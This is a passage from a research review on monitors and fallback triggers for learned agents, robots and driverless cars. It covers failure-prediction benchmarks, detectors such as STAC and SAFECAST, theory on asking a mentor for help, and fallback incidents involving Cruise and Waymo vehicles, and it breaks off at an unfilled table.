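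Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) had reported similar results a month earlier in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*. The two studies share an author, so they aren't fully independent. The October study used repeated attempts by the same agent at the same task to hold both the task and the model constant. More than 99.93 per cent of pairs came from different combinations of task and model. A score based only on past failure rates had an AUROC of 0.945 overall but exactly 0.5 within a task. Early in a run, monitors that read the agent's steps reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. One published monitor reached 0.72 overall before the agent had done anything.

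The October results are slightly more encouraging because useful signs of failure appeared later in some runs. On one set of coding tasks, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker agents. Among 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may help explain why Shi and Assunção, whose main data came from recent models, found so little.

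Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then estimated how accurate a monitor would have to be to make stopping runs likely to fail worthwhile. With a fixed amount of computation, it needed an AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 within a task, depending on that amount. Using the computation on the tasks most likely to succeed was far more effective, and in one test it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. As with the robot arms, the calculation covers only wasted effort, so a less accurate monitor could still be worth having if it prevented serious harm.

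The length of a run can also distort test results. In the robot-arm study, every failure lasted exactly 220 steps, so a score that only counted steps had an AUROC of 1.000. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues limited the comparison to an early part of each run, the AUROC of the monitor that tracked progress fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Some researchers test monitors a quarter of the way through each run, but that point depends on the run's total length, which nobody knows while a run is live. One monitor scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 after a fixed number of turns.

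These findings cast doubt on some earlier results, including the AUROC of 0.94 that Vasudev and colleagues reported for their critic. They measured it on 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks and three agents, so the score may largely reflect which tasks and agents tended to fail. That would help explain why the critic's interventions did so little good.

### Monitors that count their own violations

A monitor can't record safety violations it doesn't detect. If a delivery robot's distance sensor doesn't register a glass bus shelter, the monitor will log no violation when the robot drives into it. If testers measure safety by the monitor's log, a design can therefore score better because its monitor misses violations.

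*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) turned written laboratory rules, such as not mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach, into automatic checks on a simulated robot. In the main tests, the safety system itself counted the violations, logging 0.2 to 0.6 per run. The robot without the safety system had no such log, so the count can't show whether the system made the robot safer.

A more controlled test had a poorly trained robot pour liquids in a scenario designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. With the safety system on, violations fell from 2.8 to 0.6 per run, collisions fell from 1.9 to 0.5, and task success rose from 10 to 40 per cent. The paper describes the scoring as independent of the safety system, but its appendix explains that the researchers counted violations by replaying every run through the same set of automatic checks. This treats runs with and without the safety system equally,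 which is an improvement, but the scoring still misses violations that the monitor misses.

In another of their tests, 16 of 70 unsafe scenarios involved hazards that none of the checks covered, such as reactions that release heat. Even perfectly translated rules missed all 16, and a score based on the same checks would have recorded no violations in them. The improvement in task success is better evidence because success doesn't depend on the checks, but that improvement came from only 30 runs of each version.

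LabGuard's main claim is that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent. The two figures compare an early and a final version of the program that translates the rules, and both versions had monitors running. The drop therefore shows that better translation helped, but it doesn't measure how much safer monitors make a robot.

A sound test measures outcomes using information the monitor doesn't use. In simulation, this could be the simulator's record of spills and collisions. On a pavement, it could be a separate camera, a person reviewing video, or reports from the public.

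### How many trials are enough

A run of successful trials is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 per cent, roughly 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 per cent, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 0.049. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure.

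Most hardware tests use far fewer than 300 trials. Gao and colleagues calculate that the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 13.9 per cent after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8 per cent after 50. They also warn that robot trials may not be independent, because they often share a setup or an operator. Three hundred trials in one kitchen therefore provide less information than the formula assumes, and little evidence about failure rates in other kitchens.

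*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a hardware test with the override active, in which a robot packed reels while a monitor checked for failures and started a recovery when it detected one. In 40 trials, the monitor detected 15 of 18 failures, 13 of the 15 recoveries worked, and the robot completed 35 trials. There were no false alarms, but with only 40 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 7 per cent. The detection rate of 83 per cent is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 59 to 96 per cent.

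Deployment can supply far more data, but serious harm may be rarer still. Waymo (2026) reports that its driverless taxis had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes over 5.4 million miles in Atlanta than human drivers would have had. Serious injuries are harder to assess, because a typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injury over that distance. An equally safe fleet would have a 30 per cent chance of having none. The cars would need to drive about 13.5 million miles without such a crash to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that they were safer in this respect.

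Combining cities solves much of this problem. By March 2026, Waymo had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver in five areas. It reports 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than the human benchmark (47 fewer), which implies about 3 crashes instead of an expected 50. This is strong evidence about the whole system, but it can't show how much the monitor or the fallback contributed, because Waymo doesn't run a comparison group of taxis without them.

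### Comparing fixed and context-sensitive triggers

A fair comparison of a fixed trigger and a context-sensitive one would change only the trigger, keeping the same agent and fallback. For the delivery robot, the fixed trigger might switch whenever the failure score passes 5 per cent, while the context-sensitive one might switch at 3 per cent at the kerb and 22 per cent in mid-road. Both would run in a closed loop on the same crossings with the same traffic, and the results would be scored independently of the monitor.

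The two triggers should also have the same override rate. Otherwise, one may do better only because it intervenes more or less often. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) compares rules for overriding an agent that uses software tools. Across five of these rules, the intervention rate had a correlation of −0.87 with the score, but the comparison can't show whether the rate was the cause. Vasudev and colleagues matched the rates in one test, and their critic did little better than interventions at random moments, so most of the damage came from intervening at all.

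Designers comparing triggers have to match their override rates in a closed loop, because each override changes the situations that follow. They should also repeat the comparison at several rates, such as 1, 5 and 10 per cent of steps, because a context-sensitive trigger might be much better when an operator can rarely help but no better when help is plentiful.

A monitor should be compared with a well-tuned fixed trigger, because beating a badly chosen one is weak evidence that the monitor helps. In the robot-arm study, a timer that stopped every run at step 168 led to only 0.004 more resets per completed task than never intervening, while the monitor that tracked progress led to 0.084 more.

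The test would need to be large. Gao and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 trials of each design. By the same method, distinguishing a 2 per cent harm rate from a 1 per cent one takes about 2,300 trials of each. Running that many trials is feasible in simulation but expensive on hardware.

None of the studies described so far makes this comparison. Zhang and colleagues came close when they tested two monitors in closed loop, but the monitors handed over control at different rates. If a fair test found less harm and equal task success with the context-sensitive trigger, that would justify its extra complexity. If the results were the same, the fixed trigger would be better because engineers can verify it more easily.

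## Whether triggers still work in unfamiliar situations

Even a fair comparison of two triggers covers only the conditions tested. Designers most need a trigger in conditions for which they have no data, because the learned policy is most likely to fail there, but they cannot tune the trigger for those conditions. For example, a company that trains and tests its delivery robots in summer has to choose a threshold that will also work in snow.

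### An expert the agent has never worked with

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench (YRC stands for "yield and request control"), a benchmark that recreates this problem in simulation. The novice agent masters its training tasks alone, then faces harder or different ones alongside an expert that is good at them. At each step, a coordination policy chooses which of them acts. It can use the current observation and the novice's internal calculations, but nothing from inside the expert. Its designers must finalize it before they have access to the expert or the new tasks.

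The benchmark has 19 environments: three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. In one puzzle, the novice learns to find a key and open a door on a 5 × 5 grid, then has to do the same on an 8 × 8 grid. The games get harder, and the robot-arm tasks introduce objects with new shapes and colours.

Danesh and colleagues subtract a penalty from a policy's score for every step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks. If the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, its average is 0.2, and at α = 0.5 each expert step lowers the score by 0.1. Leaving everything to the expert then scores 5, while a policy that also earns 10 points but uses the expert for only 20 steps scores 8. At α = 1, leaving everything to the expert scores about zero. Users will value an expert's time differently, so the researchers run each policy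 at several values of α and take the area under the curve of score against α. They don't penalize the switch itself, so 20 separate one-step handovers lower the score by the same amount as one 20-step handover.

The researchers choose a threshold in a simulation that needs neither the expert nor the test tasks. The training tasks replace the test tasks, and the fully trained novice replaces the expert because it is good at the training tasks. A weakened agent replaces the novice. This agent gets half the usual training or, for the robot arm, 10 demonstrations instead of 100. For each confidence score, the researchers run the weakened agent 64 times, record the values and take every tenth percentile as a candidate threshold. They keep the candidate that earns the most reward in the simulation.

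An undertrained agent is an imperfect stand-in for a well-trained one in an unfamiliar place, because it tends to be unsure of itself, whereas the well-trained one may be confident and wrong. To know how weak to make the stand-in, the designers also need the well-trained agent's average reward in the test conditions. They accepted a stand-in that earned up to five times that reward and left out environments where they could not get even that close. The rehearsal had predicted test results poorly in many of the excluded environments, so the published results probably make it look better than a random choice of environments would.

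The researchers compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. Some methods were fixed rules: always use the expert, never use it, or toss a coin at every step. Others called the expert at random with a tuned probability, set a threshold on one of five confidence scores, or used a novelty detector. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Tuned random calls beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and a fixed rule was best in five.

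Random calls to the expert can do well when the novice is about equally bad throughout a task, because the result then depends on how often the expert acts, not when. They also gave most of the improvement in ReDAct. Comparing any new trigger with random calls at the same rate is therefore a sensible minimum.

### Better triggers exist, but nobody can yet find them in advance

Danesh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide who acts, letting it practise on the test tasks with the real expert. A designer could not do this before deployment, but it gives an idea of what is achievable. The network did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 of the 19 environments, most clearly on the robot arm tasks. On a packing task, the worst version of the network scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best ordinary method. On the other four arm tasks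 the gap was larger, at 21 to 40 per cent.

To find out why the ordinary methods fell short, Danesh and colleagues tuned the methods' thresholds under the real test conditions. This made little difference except in two of the video games. The thresholds found in rehearsal were therefore already about as good as any available. The weakness lay in the type of rule, because in many environments no single cut-off on one score separates the moments when the novice needs help from the rest. They conclude that researchers should look for methods that can use more complex rules.

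Their comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the network could represent more complex rules but had also practised under the test conditions. A simple threshold gained little from access to those conditions and a complex rule with access gained a lot, but the study doesn't report a complex rule trained without access. Such a rule might do no better than a threshold, since a flexible network can also learn patterns in the training tasks that don't hold elsewhere. The results therefore show that more complex triggers could do better in about half of these environments, but not how to obtain one before the agent meets the new conditions.

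In 15 of the 19 environments, the network did better when it received the raw observation than when it received only the novice's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to work alone does not learn easily extracted information about when it needs help.

### Robots that fail steadily

New conditions can also produce failures that barely affect a monitor's score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, tests a consistency check called STAC. Like VLA-FAIL, STAC measures how much a robot's overlapping plans disagree, but it samples a batch of plans each time and compares it with the previous batch. This keeps a policy with two good routes from being counted as inconsistent just because two samples took different ones. STAC adds up the disagreement over the run and raises an alarm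 when the total exceeds a conformal threshold set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate.

The check works well when a failing robot becomes erratic. In one simulated task, two mobile arms close a box. The policy succeeded 91 per cent of the time with familiar boxes and 41 per cent with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. With the unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99 per cent of the failures and raised false alarms in 7 per cent of the successful runs. Three other monitors, which measured how far the robot's observations differed from those in earlier successes, raised an alarm on every run with an unfamiliar box, so using them to trigger a fallback would have interrupted every run in which the policy would have succeeded.

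STAC did far worse in a task where the arms had to cover an object lying outside the range of positions in the demonstrations. Here the policy mostly failed in a steady way, which can mean stalling, drifting off course or confidently putting something in the wrong place. STAC caught only 12 per cent of these failures, hardly more than the 7 per cent of successful runs in which it raised a false alarm. It caught 65 per cent in a version of the box task with steady failures, and 44 per cent over both tasks.

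Agia therefore adds a second monitor, a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the robot is making progress. The system raises an alarm if either monitor does. In the covering task, the two monitors together caught 88 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 11 per cent of successful runs. In the box task, they caught 96 per cent of failures and raised false alarms in 14 per cent of successful runs. On a real robot pushing a chair, they caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs, though with so few failures the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

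The choice of vision-language model made a large difference. In the covering task, GPT-4o raised false alarms in more than 90 per cent of successful runs, so Agia used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. GPT-4o was the better of the two in the box task. These models date from 2024, and current ones may be much more reliable. But Agia chose the model for each task using results from the changed conditions, which a designer preparing for conditions that nobody has recorded wouldn't have.

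STAC's conformal guarantee doesn't help here, because it covers neither missed failures nor runs under changed conditions.

### Calibration that no longer fits

SAFE, a widely used failure detector, is trained on both failed and successful runs. A small network estimates the risk of failure at each step from the policy's internal activity, and the designers use successful runs to set a threshold for each step. A change of scene can shift all these estimates. Suppose that successful runs in a tidy laboratory score below 0.3, so the threshold is set at 0.3. On a cluttered table, the same network might give 0.4 to a run that is going well, causing a false alarm, or 0.2 to a failing run, causing a miss.

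In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to keep their detector working in unfamiliar situations by running the policy again with irrelevant objects added to the scene or the instruction reworded. They use these extra runs to train the risk estimate, to set the threshold, or both. They then test the detector under other changes, which for the real robot arm included new tasks, new objects, different lighting and altered starting positions.

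The table gives F1 scores, each averaged over nine alarm levels. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. π0, OpenVLA and π0-FAST are the robot policies tested.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real robot | π0-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
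| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, training only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| SAFECAST, threshold only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST, both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every column of the table. But on the real robot with π0, raising an alarm on every run gives a higher F1 score than any of the four detectors. Such an alarm would be useless as a trigger, and it scores well partly because about 58 per cent of the runs failed, judging by its F1 score. Still, a detector can score well below it only by missing many failures. At the setting meant to allow 10 per cent false alarms, SAFE scored 0.17, which implies that it caught only about a tenth of the failures. The full version of SAFECAST scored 0.30, which implies about a fifth. Even at the most sensitive of the settings averaged in the table, no detector scored above 0.67.

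With π0 on the real robot, using the disturbed runs for training raised F1 by 0.18, while using them only to set the threshold raised it by 0.04. Better thresholds also helped little in YRC-Bench. However, the paper's other measure, the area under the detector's curve as the alarm level varies, ranks the threshold-only use higher for this robot, so it remains uncertain whether the detector's score or its threshold matters more.

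Simulating more kinds of disturbance does not necessarily prepare a detector better for unfamiliar situations. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added disturbances such as changes in lighting and table texture, the detector generally did worse than with only extra objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that performance may still fall when a robot meets changes outside the chosen set, and that their method does not restore the statistical guarantee.

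Novelty scores also detect failures less accurately on unfamiliar tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* compares detectors on OpenVLA using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing gives 50 per cent. With the Mahalanobis distance, one of the scores in VLA-FAIL, balanced accuracy fell from 67 per cent on tasks used to develop the detectors to 51 per cent on unseen tasks. With the distance to the nearest neighbours in the training data, it fell from 76 to 64 per cent.

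A change of policy can matter as much as a change of task. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called LogpZO on the same tasks with two policies, and its balanced accuracy was 53 per cent with OpenVLA and 86 per cent with π0. The paper's own monitor forecasts the result of a proposed action and estimates both the present risk and the risk after that action. Adding the forecast raised a score that rewards early, correct alarms from 0.67 to 0.70 with OpenVLA and from 0.75 to 0.78 with π0. This trigger uses more information and needs no access to the fallback, but Liu and colleagues also set its thresholds on successful runs, so an unfamiliar scene could make it unreliable.

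### A theory of asking for help

Experiments can cover only the changes that researchers think of. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead work out mathematically what an agent would need to stay safe in an environment it knows nothing about. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the agent's overall chance is the product of these chances across all steps, so small risks accumulate. With a 0.1 per cent risk at each step, the agent has only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps.

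The agent never observes these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers. It has two aims as the number of steps *T* grows. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe should approach the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks should approach zero. The proof that both are possible rests on four main assumptions:

- The mentor always answers and follows a fixed policy. This policy can be imperfect, but then the agent is only guaranteed to be nearly as safe as an imperfect mentor.
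- The mentor's policy belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some families, the states must also be partly random.
- Advice carries over between similar states. Using the mentor's action for state *x*′ in state *x* changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between *x* and *x*′, where *L* is a constant.
- The agent can measure how far its present state is from those it has asked about.

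The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a state within a distance ε of the current one, the agent goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then, so that it keeps learning. The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, *M*, and the distance check limits the added risk from each mistake to *L*ε, so the total added risk is at most *L*ε*M*. If *L* is 0.1, ε is 0.01 and the agent makes 20 mistakes, the total added risk is at most 2 per cent.

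A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but leads to more questions. The upper bound on the number of questions that the distance check triggers grows in proportion to 1/ε<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of features that describe a state. Halving ε multiplies this bound by four with two features and by 1,024 with ten.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect the situations they face next and that can never start over. They also prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's. The limits on added risk and on the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both shrink roughly in proportion to *T*<sup>−1/(2*n*+2)</sup>, where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the number of features describing the agent's surroundings. Halving these limits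 takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about four million times as many with ten. These are worst-case limits and a real agent may learn faster, but the theorem guarantees little for a robot that uses hundreds of features.

Plaut and colleagues prove that without the assumption of a simple family of rules, an agent that asks the mentor for help at a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of possible states into many sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in the next section.

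If an agent asks 1,000 times in a million steps, with 10,000 sections and an *L* of 1, it can know the right action in at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere it guesses wrong half the time, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025. Across 900,000 steps these risks add up to 11.25, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e<sup>−11.25</sup>, or about one in 77,000.

### When similar states need different actions

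The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that advice carries over between similar states. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. A 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre one usually carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one is a good guide to the other. But if the risk rises sharply above 3 millimetres, the two spots may need different treatment.

Suppose the agent asks whenever the nearest known case differs by more than 0.2 millimetres. A doctor has told it to leave a 3-millimetre spot alone. It then sees a 3.1-millimetre spot, and its learning algorithm again proposes leaving it alone. The agent doesn't ask, because the difference is only 0.1 millimetres, and it makes the mistake that the rule should prevent. If the mistake raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.5, *L* has to be at least 5 per millimetre, and the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.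 If the risk jumps at a precise size, no value of *L* is large enough and there is no guarantee.

Plaut and colleagues answer that a better description of the X-rays would place these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need that description itself, only a measure of distance that agrees with it. The difficulty then lies in building a novelty detector that responds to differences that matter for safety and ignores others. A delivery robot's camera images of a crossing may differ in only a few dozen pixels when the light changes from green to red, while images of the same green light in sun and in rain differ almost everywhere. If its detector compared pixels, the robot would ask for help in the rain and might cross on a red light.

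The experiments suggest that current detectors often don't meet this requirement. The monitors that flagged every unfamiliar box responded to differences that didn't matter, and in YRC-Bench the novelty detector did significantly worse than confidence scores in 10 of the 19 environments. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it is about agents that keep learning from the mentor's answers, and the agents in YRC-Bench had no chance to learn from the expert.

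### What each view can claim

None of these experiments tested a verified limit on distance or speed. Supporters of such limits can fairly argue that these limits avoid the main weakness found here, but an icy road can invalidate a braking calculation as thoroughly as clutter invalidates a calibrated threshold.

STAC detected nearly every failure with the unfamiliar boxes without a list of causes, which supports using measured uncertainty as a trigger. The theory also supports asking for help in unfamiliar states, if the measure of distance is right. But a false-alarm rate set in the laboratory may not hold elsewhere, and a robot may be unsafe even when its monitor raises no alarm.

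The network trained on the test conditions is the best evidence for triggers that respond to the situation or to intervention value. Its reward included a penalty for using help, so it learned when an override was worth the penalty, and it often did much better than any threshold. But it learned this by watching the expert act in the new conditions. Like the replays in Zhang and colleagues' study, it depended on outcomes that a designer doesn't have before deployment.

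These studies offer little evidence for or against training agents to choose their own fallback. GracefulRL made a model more cautious in subjects outside its training, which is encouraging, but none of the studies trained an agent to ask for help and then gave it an unfamiliar expert. One reason to try such training is that agents trained to work alone were found to carry little usable information about their need for help.

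A designer can therefore rely more on a richer trigger the longer the unfamiliar conditions have lasted. In the first snow, the delivery company has no records of what happens when an operator takes over on ice, so it would be safer to rely on speed limits calculated for slippery pavements, with an uncertainty score as an extra reason to call for help. After a few weeks, it could start training a trigger on the results of those calls, provided it also records what happens when the robots carry on alone.

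## Whether stopping or slowing is the safer choice

A speed limit for icy pavements protects people only if the robot is safer when it moves slowly, and calling for help is useful only if the robot can wait safely where it is. Every trigger likewise assumes that *q*, the chance of failure under the fallback policy, is low in the state where the monitor switches. The best evidence about *q* comes from driverless cars, because their makers have to tell regulators when a fallback goes wrong.

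### The minimal risk condition

A driverless car's fallback should bring the car to what engineers call a **minimal risk condition**. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) follows the engineering body SAE International in defining this as a condition to which a person or the driving system brings the car to reduce the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not complete its trip. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it more plainly as where the car stops and what it does while stopped.

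A minimal risk condition is the best state available, which may still be dangerous. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), a United Nations working group preferred "minimal" to "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available. In two examples from BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault on a fast road might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might halt at once.

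Suppose a car's main sensor fails and the car brakes to a halt in its lane. On an empty street this is almost harmless, because any driver who comes along is moving slowly and can see the car. On a motorway, a driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 120 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver will hit it at about 22 m/s, or 79 km/h. If the car stops on a railway crossing, a train approaching at 30 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 450 metres to stop.

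A car that stops on an ambulance's route may be in no danger itself, but it can harm a patient several streets away by delaying the ambulance. SAE's definition leaves out this harm because it mentions only crashes.

The danger of stopping also grows the longer the car waits for help. Suppose that a car stopped in a motorway lane has a 1 per cent chance each minute of being hit by another vehicle. If help takes 20 minutes, the total risk is about 18 per cent. On a quiet street, where the risk is 0.01 per cent a minute, the total is 0.2 per cent. If the learned policy had a 5 per cent chance of crashing on the way to a lay-by, the car should continue to the lay-by if it is on the motorway but stop at once if it is on the quiet street.

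### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. Two documents explain what the taxi did next. One is the recall report Cruise filed in November 2023 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. The other is an investigation Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, published in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

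The taxi detected something in its lane and braked, but too late to slow by more than half a mile per hour. It hit the woman at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. It was then stable and should have stayed there.

Cruise's cars often stayed where they were after a collision, but in some cases they pulled over to avoid blocking traffic. The software wrongly classified this collision as an impact on the taxi's side, so the taxi pulled over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, and stopped again only when it detected an imbalance between its wheels. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

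Pulling over after a collision usually seems more considerate than stopping in the lane, and on a motorway it is often safer, but unlike stopping, it requires the car to identify what it has hit. Moving when someone is trapped underneath can also do much more harm than stopping unnecessarily. Suppose that dragging someone is ten times as harmful as a collision from behind, and that waiting in the lane carries a 1 per cent chance of such a collision. The car should then move only if the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.9 per cent.

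Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that a car would remain stationary in the same circumstances. It estimated that, before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three used earlier, it would take about 30 million miles without such a collision to show that the rate was below even one per 10 million miles. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but a tester who placed a dummy under a stationary car might have found it within hours.

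### Blocking emergency crews

Stopping can also endanger people. Robotaxis blocked first responders in a series of incidents that led Texas to tighten its rules, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (June 2026). The new regulations require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Better rules for when a car should stop cannot replace response plans, because a fire crew blocked by an empty car needs to know whom to call and how to move it.

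These incidents would count as successes under a monitor that scores only collisions, because the car detected that it could not continue, stopped and hit nobody. To count the harm, a designer would have to include delay to other people in the fallback's loss. That loss can change within seconds, for example when an ambulance turns into the street behind the car.

Making the car move out of the way can also fail. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including public and school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, which Waymo filed with NHTSA in December 2025, a software release that August led some cars to drive on after stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing. The software had determined that the cars were in the bus's way, but children might still have been crossing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions,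 and it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, which began when Waymo changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A change to another component can therefore make a context-dependent fallback unsafe, even if the fallback itself stays the same. Waymo's correction made the cars prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing its path.

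### Carrying on into a closed road

The opposite error is continuing when the car should slow down or stop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on freeways and drive through them at speed. In six events on 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall.

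Waymo gives two possible causes for this behaviour. Some cars may not have recognised the construction zone, in which case almost any trigger that relied on the same perception would also fail. Others may have given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, so that entering the works looked safer. A monitor that estimated the value of each option could make the same error in comparing risks.

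The updated software recognises construction zones better and gives them more weight. It also slows the car when it detects that the car *may* be in one, which is a sensible use of a graded fallback. Waymo also let remote staff help more when a car enters such a zone, and improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles there. Cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June.

Stopping would not have been a good response in all of these events. A car that detects its mistake halfway through a row of cones may be safest creeping forward to a gap. At the closed ramps, the better fallback would have been to stay on the original road before entering the ramp.

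Slowing can be the wrong response even when a car perceives the hazard correctly. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and proceeded at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they might slow for such a flood but not stop.

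Slowing works well against dangers that are smaller at low speed, such as a child who might step out from behind a van. It does much less against a flood too deep to cross, an approaching train or a missing bridge, because the car still reaches the hazard. A monitor that reduces speed as risk rises therefore needs to distinguish these hazards and stop the car for them.

### What the United Nations regulation requires

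In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules exist in two versions with the same technical content but different legal force. UN Regulation No. 185 will bind the countries that apply it, which are likely to include the EU's members, Japan and South Korea. The other version is a template, and countries such as the United States and China must decide whether to make it domestic law.

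The binding version is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties (at least 13) object within six months. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the June vote was unanimous and that officials expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

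The regulation uses the term "mitigated risk condition" instead of "minimal risk condition", which is more accurate because a stop may reduce the danger without making it small. It distinguishes systems that can ask a person in the vehicle to take over from those that cannot. For the first kind, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if that person is missing or doesn't respond.

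According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which describes proposed guidance, the rules determine when a car must do this but not how it should reach its final state or what that state should be. The guidance expects a complete stop with the parking brake on. Its examples of acceptable outcomes include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space. The motorway example shows that the risks of these outcomes can differ by a factor of ten or more.

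Consumer Reports (2026), commenting on the draft, notes that a car must also react appropriately to priority vehicles and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic. These requirements narrow the choice of fallback but don't rank the options. The regulation instead relies on the manufacturer's safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and on monitoring after the cars are on the road.

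That monitoring may miss some bad stops. In April 2026 SAE pointed out a gap in the draft, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises. Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition when it needed one. They did not have to report a car that reached it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation left undefined, or that came into conflict with other road users on the way. Under that item, a car that stopped on a railway crossing and left before a train came would count as a success. Regulators need to know where cars stopped to judge whether stopping is safe.

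### Choosing among several fallbacks

One remedy is to give the car several fallbacks and let it choose between them based on the situation. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) classifies the manoeuvres a car can use to reach a minimal risk condition and sets out principles for deciding which it can perform. To compare the manoeuvres, a designer can split *q* into the risk on the way to the stopping place and the risk while waiting there.

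The table gives made-up figures for a car with a failing camera on a motorway. The last column assumes the steering is also faulty, so the risk on the way rises to 30 per cent for the shoulder and 60 per cent for the exit.

| Fallback | Risk on the way | Risk while waiting | Total | Total with faulty steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
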